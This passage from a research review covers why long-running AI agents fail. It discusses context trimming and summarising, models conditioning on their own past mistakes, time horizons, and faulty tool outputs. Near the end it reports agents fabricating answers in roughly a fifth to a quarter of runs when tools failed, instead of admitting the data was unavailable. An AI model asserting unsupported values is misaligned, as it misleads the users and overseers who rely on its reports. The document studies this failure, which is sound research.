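Longer runs ended inconclusively more often, but context length may not be the cause, because harder questions also lead to longer runs. To account for difficulty, Xia and colleagues ran each question five times and grouped the questions by how often the model succeeded. Even on questions that a model usually got right, its failed runs were often inconclusive. The agent could have found the answer in these runs, so it seems to have stopped too early.

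To see what was in the context of such runs, the researchers had a model label each step as struggling if its reasoning showed repeated failures or no progress. A run's struggle score is the percentage of its steps labeled this way. Among runs of similar length, those with higher scores generally ended inconclusively more often, as did longer runs among those with similar scores. This suggests that both length and traces of failure contribute to inconclusive endings.

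The evidence is correlational, though. A run that goes badly for another reason, such as a poor first guess, would also be both long and full of struggling steps. The measure is also partly circular. Under the labelling instructions, a step counts as struggling if the model states that it cannot find the answer, which is roughly how an agent gives up, and the score covers all steps, presumably including the last.

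Xia and colleagues also tried prompting the agent to continue searching, up to twice, when a run ended inconclusively. On BrowseComp, the rate of inconclusive failures fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. They suggest that the agent reaches the same conclusion again because the failed attempts remain in the context. The agents may also have run out of ideas. The next experiment helps to decide between these explanations because it changes the context instead of adding an instruction.

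### Seven ways to shorten the context

Xia and colleagues compared seven methods of three kinds. Three methods summarise the run so far and continue from the summary. One does this when the context reaches a set length, one every ten turns, and one when the agent was struggling in half of the last ten steps. Another three trim the context. The first waits until the context reaches a set length, then discards all tool outputs except the last. The second keeps only the three latest turns in full and drops older tool outputs, and the third does the same but adds summaries. The seventh method, FoldAgent, isolates parts of the work by having the main agent hand a task to a sub-agent, which works in its own context and returns only a summary of the outcome.

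These are the results on BrowseComp, where "unfinished" means that the run hit a limit before the agent answered:

| Method | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Tool calls | Inconclusive | Unfinished | GLM-4.7 accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0% | 33.8% | 27.7 |
| Summarise at a set length | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% | 49.0% | 62.8 |
| Summarise every ten turns | 46.6% | 53.7 | 1.8% | 38.4% | 44.0% | 65.3 |
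| Summarise when struggling | 45.8% | 53.4 | 4.6% | 37.0% | 46.8% | 58.6 |
| Discard old tool outputs | 44.6% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% | 46.0% | 46.3 |
| Keep the latest turns | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% | 42.0% | 50.3 |
| Keep the latest turns and summarise | 48.2% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% | 44.6% | 50.1 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% | 44.0% | 65.8 |

Every method raised accuracy by at least 8 points. The same agents kept searching and found more answers once the old text was removed, so a lack of ideas does not fully explain their earlier failures. However, most of the inconclusive failures did not become correct answers. When Qwen3.5 summarised at a set length, its inconclusive failures fell by 51 points, but unfinished runs rose by 38 points and correct answers by only 11.6. Some of the unfinished runs might have succeeded if allowed more than 100 turns.

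No method was best for both Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Sub-agents gave Qwen3.5 its highest accuracy. They also raised GLM-5.0's accuracy from 44.6% to 60.0%, the best result among the three setups Xia and colleagues tried with that model. With GLM-4.7, sub-agents did no better than simpler methods on BrowseComp, and on BrowseComp-Plus they reached 71.2%, compared with 80.2% for keeping only the latest turns. Xia and colleagues conclude that delegation suits models with stronger agentic abilities. That seems plausible, since the main agent has to decide what to delegate, but they tested only three models. Many of the smaller differences in the table are within the variation between repeated runs, which was often 2 to 4 points.

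### How much of the gain is extra searching?

Qwen3.5 made 2.6 times as many tool calls with sub-agents, so part of its gain could come from doing more work, regardless of the state of its context. Xia and colleagues accept this and describe context management as a way of using more computation on a question.

For a fair comparison, the plain agent should get the same number of tool calls, for example by running it several times on each question and taking the most common answer. With eight runs, Qwen3.5 reached 52.7% on BrowseComp. This took about 174 tool calls per question, three times as many as the sub-agents needed to reach 54.0%. The plain agent's accuracy rose to 62.3% when Xia and colleagues dropped runs that gave up or gave an uncertain answer before taking the most common one, because confident answers were right 78% of the time.

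They also combined the methods for shortening the context with repeated runs and this filter, and compared everything at equal numbers of tool calls. The best of these methods still beat the plain agent on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where inconclusive failures were rarer, the plain agent did as well or better. So extra searching can explain all of the gain on xbench-DeepSearch, but only part of it on the other two benchmarks.

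Much of the gain may also require relatively few extra tool calls. When Qwen3.5 discarded old tool outputs only after the context reached 64,000 tokens, it averaged 29.8 tool calls and got 41.8% right. That was about 8 more calls than the plain agent made, and accuracy was 6.8 points higher. Discarding them at 32,000 tokens took another 11 calls and added 2.8 points.

These experiments all involve search, where an agent can often drop a useless page without harm. Xia and colleagues note that agents may fail in different ways on other long tasks, such as software development.

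### What summaries lose

According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), summarising is the default method in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The full history usually stays in storage, but the agent works from the summary. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues explain in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) why agents don't write a fresh summary from the full history each time. Summarising a history of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes with a single call to Claude Fable 5. Each new summary therefore builds on the previous one, so whatever one summary leaves out is also missing from the next.

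The basic difficulty is that the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what later steps will require (*KVMem*, 2026). A detail that seems minor now may matter later. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases tend to be lost first. For example, a summary may keep the fact that a drug works against several related enzymes but lose the measurements of how well it works against each.

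Tirmazi and colleagues put a list of 15,000 items into the context, had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it, and asked whether particular items had been on the list. Although they told the service in advance that only such questions would follow, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure that records which items belong to a set, made far fewer errors in the same amount of space. A long list with no pattern is about the worst possible material for a prose summary, so we can infer little about ordinary coding sessions from this result. It is more relevant to agents that handle inventories, account numbers or rows of a table.

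*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) observes that a summary restates the agent's work in a different voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. An agent that does not know what the summary left out also has little reason to look for it. *You don't need long context* (2026) notes that coding agents often have to find crucial information again after a summary, and may lose preferences the user stated earlier.

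*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BrowseComp in which badly timed summaries led an agent to a wrong answer. The agent had to verify four facts and combine them to arrive at "Medusa mushroom". Summaries at fixed intervals erased facts it had already verified, and it guessed "Morel mushroom".

They also counted how often answers changed across 12 successive summaries, using a small Qwen model on olympiad mathematics. Wrong answers became right 1,486 times and right answers became wrong 1,009 times, so about 40% of the changes were harmful. The summaries may not have caused all of these changes, since the model kept reasoning after each one. Skipping every summary when the current answer was already right would have raised the model's score from 41.4% to 52.9%. No real agent could follow that rule, because it would have to know which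 answers are right.

Li and colleagues' method, SelfCompact, prompts the model at regular intervals to decide whether to summarise. Under a short list of criteria, the model should summarise when it has resolved part of the task, and wait when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must quote from the run to support its decision. Averaged over three search benchmarks, GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy was 36.6% without summaries, 41.5% when it summarised at a fixed context length and 46.4% with SelfCompact. When the model could summarise at any time but had no criteria, accuracy was 41.0%. The criteria therefore account for most of the improvement, at least in the open-weight models tested.

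SelfCompact cost 46% less per question than running GLM-4.7-Flash without summaries, but more than summarising at a fixed length ($0.07 compared with $0.05). The advice not to summarise when stuck seems to conflict with Xia and colleagues' view that the agent most needs to lose traces of failed searches. In their comparison, summarising when the agent was struggling worked about as well as summarising at a fixed length, which doesn't clearly favour either position.

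Another approach is to shorten the context but keep the original text available. *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026), an agent for materials research, uses at most 200,000 tokens, even with models that advertise a million. It leaves the newest messages intact, cuts somewhat older tool outputs to their beginning and end, replaces still older ones with placeholders, and removes the oldest messages. It keeps the full history on disk, with a one-line summary of each step that it can search when it needs an exact value or file path.

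This helps only if the agent goes back and looks. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compares putting the whole of a long chemistry simulation report in an agent's context with letting the agent open individual sections. When the models had to open sections, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2, although the second difference was not statistically significant in the main comparison. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss. In one run, GPT-5.1 had a value of 2.75065 from a file of its own, truncated it to 2.750 and chose that answer. It never opened the report, which gave the correct value, 2.751.

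## Experiments on the number of steps and on an agent's own past mistakes

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues published experiments that separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of a model's own past mistakes. They used a task so simple that a model could fail only by making errors in carrying it out.

The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn the user names one or more words, and the model looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires and the user's words provide the plan, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

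Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy measures whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. One mistake makes every later total wrong but lowers turn accuracy only on the turn where it happens. If turn accuracy falls during a run, the model must be getting worse at the updates themselves.

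The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, a difference that a one-turn test would not have shown.

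The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they added given numbers to a running total, and fell fastest when they also had to look the numbers up. They seem to struggle most with keeping track of a changing state while doing something else. A real agent could do these sums in code, so the trends matter more than the number of turns.

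### Planting errors in the history

Turn accuracy fell as runs got longer, which could be due to the longer context or to the mistakes in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Even when all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong answers. The number of turns was the same in each case, so the errors must have caused the additional drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning.

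Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. Larger models are better at this kind of prediction.

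The planted errors were in the model's own answers, not in tool outputs. A bad tool output might start the same process once the agent has repeated the false value in its own reasoning, but this experiment did not test that.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that a pattern resembling it appears in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). These estimates are rough, since an agent may repeat a failed action only because it can't find a better one.

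### Thinking helps, but not everywhere

Thinking models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Prompting a model to reason step by step did not have this effect, and Gemma 3 models still did worse when the history contained flawed examples of such reasoning.

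Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning trains the model to get the task right rather than to continue the text plausibly, and the setup deleted the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so it approached each turn afresh. They also noticed that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model can easily ignore those answers in this task, because the context still contains every word the user has named and the model can recompute the total from those words. An agent often can't ignore its earlier work. If it has edited a file based on a wrong value, for example, it has to deal with that file.

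Thinking protects models less well when they have to engage with the wrong answer. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 thinking models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to verify each before solving the problem themselves. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, a single wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19% and that of Qwen3-32B from 55% to 31%. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. With so few problems, these two smaller drops could be partly chance, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall on another competition.

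The models still did much worse on most benchmarks when they were told in the prompt that the solution was wrong. In runs where the model correctly rejected the solution on its own, the Nemotron models matched or exceeded their normal accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its own. In a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions they wrote without seeing it. Models seem able to reject an answer and still reuse the steps that led to it. This is a potential problem for guards that send corrective directives, because the agent still has the rejected reasoning in its context when it revises.

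Most of these wrong solutions came from other models, so the effect is not limited to a model's own mistakes. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) instead took a model's most common wrong answer to a problem, inserted it as the model's previous reply and asked the question again. Performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In tests with more turns, raising the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14%.

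The tests of these three models used only 43 spatial problems and 50 coding problems, and the model had already failed each coding problem once. The user also never told the model that its earlier answer was wrong. An agent that runs its code and sees an error message has better evidence of its mistake, so it may recover more often.

### Checking, voting and forgetting

Sinha and colleagues prompted models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it from the beginning if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. A guard with its own context would keep the checks from filling the agent's context, but it might also make arithmetic mistakes.

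Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn helped only slightly, even when the votes used as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning. But Cheng and colleagues found that voting worked much better than revision on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own solution, while a vote over independent attempts, which contained none of the earlier mistakes, kept improving.

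Training may also help. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes. These models did 43 to 60% better with bad contexts than models given the same kind of training without the mistakes.

The simplest remedy was to remove older turns from the history. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it was given only its most recent turns, and it did better the fewer it was given. But the running-total task suits this remedy unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total and the new word. Sinha and colleagues point out that a fixed window of recent turns does not suit tasks in which later steps depend on much earlier ones.

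### Nine models on runs of up to 32 steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (August 2026) tests nine models on such tasks over 10,664 runs. Six are open models with up to 671 billion parameters, and three are commercial. In three of the four task families, the user supplies the operations, and the model has to track several account balances, follow one variable through a series of assignments, or apply edits to a short string in order. The fourth is closer to real agent work. The model uses a tool to follow a hidden chain, and each call reveals where to look next, so the model can't plan the whole route in advance.

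These are the success rates on the tool-use task, ordered by the result at eight steps:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
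| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every figure is a rounded multiple of 1/15, which suggests that each comes from only 15 runs. DeepSeek-V3's 27% would then be 4 successes out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 52%. That is clearly below its perfect score at two steps, but most of the differences between models at 16 steps could be due to chance. Some failures may also have little to do with reasoning, since 21% of runs across the whole study included a turn that the program could not parse as a valid action.

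The paper concludes that success follows the geometric formula r^H, which fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. However, the strongest models on the tool-use task don't fit it well. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 27% of the time over 16 steps, which implies a per-step reliability of about 0.92 if reliability is constant. It should then have succeeded 72% of the time over four steps and 52% over eight, but it succeeded 100% and 67% of the time. For Qwen2.5-72B, the formula predicts 37% over eight steps, but the actual rate was 87%. These models' success rates stayed high at first and then fell rather suddenly, so a test of up to four steps would have given almost no warning of the drop.

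The paper's projections to longer runs are harder to accept. It gives a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 over 8 steps and 0.24 over 100. But 0.61^8 is about 0.02, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. Perhaps the paper applies the formula to each combination of model and task separately and then averages the results. Such an average falls slowly because a few nearly perfect combinations keep succeeding after the others have dropped to zero. In that case, 0.24 would mean that about a quarter of the combinations almost never fail, and it would not predict any particular agent's success rate.

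The models are also small, old or both, and the tasks are synthetic. The study is good evidence that success can fall steeply with the number of dependent steps, but its rates are not reliable estimates for current agents.

### When a shorter context makes things worse

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also tries to separate the number of steps from the length of the context. In the three task families where the user supplies the operations, each model worked on the same problems under three conditions:

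- **Natural:** one operation per turn, with the full history in the context.
- **Compressed:** the same operations and turns, but with only recent history and a carried-over record of the current state.
- **Padded:** all the operations in a single turn.

Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% in the natural condition, 50% in the compressed condition, and 33% in the padded condition. The compressed condition's drop was significantly larger than the natural condition's. The padded condition's drop was not clearly different from the natural condition's, although its success was lower to begin with. The paper concludes that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, causes the decline.

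That conclusion goes too far. The compressed condition shortens the context, but it also removes the original operations, so the model can't go back to them to correct a mistake in the carried-over state. The result shows that losing the history can hurt more than the shorter text helps. The experiment also can't rule out harm from the tens of thousands of tokens that tools often return, because 32 short operations take up little space by current standards. A cleaner test would keep the steps and necessary information fixed and add only irrelevant text, as Du and colleagues did with filler.

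This also explains why search agents found more answers when researchers trimmed their context. A web search that found nothing usually has no bearing on the next one, so forgetting it does little harm, though the agent may repeat the search. An account balance, however, depends on every earlier operation on that account. Many tasks involve both kinds of information. An agent that moves a database to a new server can probably forget the commands that failed for a trivial reason, but it must remember which tables it has already moved. Trimming context based on what later steps depend on therefore makes more sense than trimming it by age.

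### How long current agents stay reliable

Newer models can complete far more steps on simple tasks. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn of the running-total task while getting at least 80% of the totals right. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 9,800 steps. The best models that had to answer without reasoning could handle no more than six words.

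For more realistic work, the usual measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The 50% horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the task length, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time, and it corresponds to Ord's half-life. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

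A time horizon does not count steps, but a rough conversion shows how much has changed. If a week-long task takes an agent 1,000 steps, the agent must average no more than about one fatal error (one it never repairs) per 1,400 steps to succeed at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3's results on the 16-step tool-use task correspond to about one fatal error per 12 steps.

The horizons are uncertain because METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long they would take a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty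 rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an agent that works unsupervised. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. If the risk of failure were constant, the 99% horizon would be 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or about 35 minutes for a model with a 40-hour horizon. But the risk varies between tasks. METR reports that on tasks close to its horizon of about two hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore came from particular tasks it couldn't do, where running it again would not have helped.

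Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's measurements and a general capability index. Naam finds that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 177 times that in Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

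If the two OpenAI figures describe similar models and tasks, length explains only part of the failures. An agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks, with a constant risk of failure, should reach 80% at about 50 minutes, not 12. Many short tasks must then fail for other reasons, such as vague requests, missing background knowledge or impossible goals. METR's tasks largely avoid these problems because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The newest models still have trouble with tasks that have these problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

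## Experiments that feed agents false, irrelevant or incomplete tool outputs

In the running-total experiments, the wrong numbers were in the model's own earlier answers. To isolate the effect of a bad tool output, researchers have to change only what the agent's tools return. Several groups did this in 2026. Some counted wrong answers, some failed tasks, and one the faults that agents didn't notice. These different measures explain much of the apparent disagreement about which faults are worst.

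### When wrong evidence is worse than none

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave an agent up to eight steps to answer a question by searching Wikipedia articles. They ran it on the same questions under three conditions. In the clean condition, the search tool returned genuine evidence. In the shuffled condition, it returned paragraphs from other articles in the question's collection instead of the ones requested. In the no-evidence condition, it returned none, so the agent had to rely on what it had learned in training. The prompt, tools, step limit and model settings stayed the same, so any difference in the scores must come from the returned text.

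Without the no-evidence condition, the experiment could show that bad results make a tool less useful, but not whether the agent would have done better with no results.

The agents worked on two datasets, HotpotQA and FEVER. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and answers are scored by F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely their words match those of the correct answer. In FEVER, the agent judges whether a claim is true according to the evidence, and the score is the percentage of claims it judges correctly.

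| Task | Model | No evidence | Clean | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 42.1 | 0.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |
| | GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| FEVER (accuracy) | Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 84.2 | 11.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 68.2 | 3.1 |

Every model did worse with shuffled evidence than with none. Compared with no evidence, good search results raised GPT-4o's score by 13 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by 50. GPT-4o could answer many of the questions from memory, so its score could fall further than those of the smaller models. We can learn little about the harm from shuffled evidence from Llama's HotpotQA result, because its score without evidence was already close to zero.

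A low score can mean a wrong answer or no answer. With shuffled evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, which suggests that it often ran out of steps while still looking for relevant evidence. The shuffled scores on FEVER are also far below chance, so many of those runs may have ended without a usable verdict. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the harm caused by believing false evidence from the harm caused by fruitless searching. A guard could reduce the harm from fruitless searching fairly easily, for example by having the agent answer from memory after several irrelevant results.

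Zhang and colleagues varied the HotpotQA test with Qwen2.5-7B to see what the result depended on. A better search tool, which could return the correct articles directly, raised the clean score to 54.9 but barely changed the scores without evidence (22.6) and with shuffled paragraphs (4.8). They then replaced the shuffled paragraphs with the distractors that HotpotQA supplies for each question. An ordinary search engine is more likely to return paragraphs like these than random ones. The score was 9.5, still less than half the score without evidence.

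They also ran a small test with a calculator on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The faulty calculator shifted whole numbers by about 10% and gave the same wrong number whenever the agent repeated a calculation. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of the problems with a working calculator, 52% without calculator results and 14% with the faulty one. The faulty calculator therefore led the model to fail on at least 38 problems that it solved without calculator results.

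### One wrong result or many

The damage was much smaller when only the first search result was a distractor and the agent could get clean results by searching again. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 when all the results were clean.

Zhang and colleagues also describe two ways in which runs fail. In the first, concentrated anchoring, an early wrong result sets the direction of the run. They report that corrupting only the first result accounted for a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B. In the second, distributed trust collapse, performance collapses when bad results continue. They saw this with GPT-4o, which was much less affected by a single bad result. The claim about Qwen is hard to reconcile with its score of 39.1, but the two analyses score runs differently, one by F1 and the other by whether the answer passes a threshold, and they may have used different kinds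 of wrong result. The evidence that persistent bad results ruin runs with both models is stronger than the evidence for two distinct patterns.

If a bad first result often decides a run, a guard might be able to predict failure early. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict failure from what is visible after the first search, including how many words the question, query and returned title share, how long the texts are, and how often the agent hedges. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one; guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.849 for Llama-3.1-8B.

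These figures probably make the predictor look better than it is. The test mixed runs with clean, shuffled and distractor evidence, and nearly all the shuffled runs failed. A predictor can score well on such a mixture just by recognising that the returned title is unrelated to the query. Leaving out the shuffled runs lowered the AUC only to 0.751 and 0.763, but the clean and distractor runs also had very different success rates. When every run began with a distractor and then received clean results, the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.516. The features seem to show whether the first result was bad, which is useful to a guard, but they hardly show whether the agent will recover from it.

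An agent that expresses doubt about a tool's output does not reliably recover from the error. Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when it hedged more in its first step. It could express uncertainty about a result and still follow it.

### Noise modelled on user logs

Shuffled paragraphs are convenient for an experiment, but real tools fail in more varied ways. For *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers went through many logs of people using agents and picked out the problems that were both common and harmful. Some, such as contradictory instructions, came from users, and others came from tools.

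The benchmark has five kinds of tool noise, which it illustrates with an airline passenger's question about baggage. The correct record shows an economy ticket with one bag. In an execution failure, the tool returns a "service unavailable" error. An incomplete response leaves out the cabin class, and an erroneous one shows a first-class ticket with three bags. A misleading response has the right number of bags but adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra ones free. A redundant response mixes the answer with time zones and log numbers.

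A language model wrote the noise for each task. The researchers repeatedly adjusted its instructions so that the noise harmed a strong reference agent as much as possible while the task remained solvable, then used the same instructions for every model they tested. The kinds of noise come from real use, but this tuning set their severity. The results therefore show how agents cope with noise chosen to hurt them, and would overstate the losses from ordinary tool problems.

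These are the models' success rates on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with clean tools and with tool noise. The percentage in brackets is the drop relative to the clean rate.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 → 0.48 (32%) | 0.73 → 0.57 (22%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.65 → 0.41 (37%) | 0.69 → 0.46 (33%) |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.74 → 0.48 (35%) | 0.75 → 0.56 (25%) |
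| GLM-4.5 | 0.62 → 0.42 (32%) | 0.70 → 0.49 (30%) |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.57 → 0.34 (40%) | 0.87 → 0.56 (36%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 → 0.37 (37%) | 0.60 → 0.37 (38%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 → 0.31 (45%) | 0.58 → 0.31 (47%) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.51 → 0.31 (39%) | 0.63 → 0.40 (37%) |
| o3 | – | 0.70 → 0.57 (19%) |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 0.81 → 0.61 (25%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 0.53 → 0.37 (30%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.52 → 0.34 (35%) | – |
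| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.55 → 0.35 (36%) | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.47 → 0.31 (34%) | – |
| LongCat-Flash | 0.74 → 0.48 (35%) | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 → 0.30 (46%) | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.53 → 0.28 (47%) | – |

Across all the benchmarks and both kinds of noise, the average loss was 20.8%. Tool noise caused a larger loss than user noise, perhaps because a model can often infer what a confused user meant but not what a database contains.

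*AgentNoiseBench* concludes that better reasoning does not make agents more robust, because thinking models had lower robustness scores in most scenarios. These models sometimes mistook the noise for a meaningful clue and built an elaborate argument around it. But on τ²-bench, six of the eight models tested with and without thinking lost a smaller share of their success to noise when thinking was on, so thinking seems to help in some settings and not in others.

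Execution failures reduced success the most, to an average of 0.31. For GPT-5.2 on the retail tasks, success fell from 73% with clean tools to 35% with execution failures, 41% with incomplete responses, 50% with erroneous ones, 55% with misleading ones and 67% with redundant ones. These detailed figures need some caution because, in one of the search tables, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two DeepSeek models have identical scores in every column, which must be a mistake.

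For most models, noise in the middle of a run did more damage than noise at the beginning or end. The suggested explanation is that an agent is still cautious at the beginning and has few choices left at the end, while in the middle it acts on earlier findings that it treats as settled. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the small effect of a single wrong first search result.

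*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and added random tool failures, changes to how tools must be called, and irrelevant events such as spam emails. With this noise, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting succeeded on 35.4% of tasks, and most of the other models succeeded on less than 20%.

They also varied the amount of noise for Claude 4 Sonnet on 160 tasks. It succeeded on 31.2% without noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% with a medium amount and 8.1% with a lot. The gain from a little noise is about six tasks and is probably chance. Occasional failures and interruptions seem to do little harm, but frequent ones can make an agent fail almost every task. Since little of this noise is false information, the experiment doesn't show how well agents detect wrong data.

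### Breaking real files and databases

Kaynar and colleagues built the testbed behind the truncated revenue report to test whether agents admit that they could not get the data. Its eight tools work on real files with real access permissions, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known correct answer and another way to reach it, and the minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task.

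The testbed can produce nine faults. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up half the time when the agent tries again. The other six always persist: denied permission, a required login, a missing file, malformed output, partial data and a command that exits with an error. Four agents worked through every suitable combination of task and fault three times, which gave 2,100 runs with a planned fault. In 118 of these, the fault never occurred because the agent did not make the call that would have triggered it, but Kaynar and colleagues kept these runs in the results.

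A language model compared each final answer with the correct one. It labeled a run as fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. A second model agreed with 94% of these labels. Some of the honest failures may be runs the agent never finished.

| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
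|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
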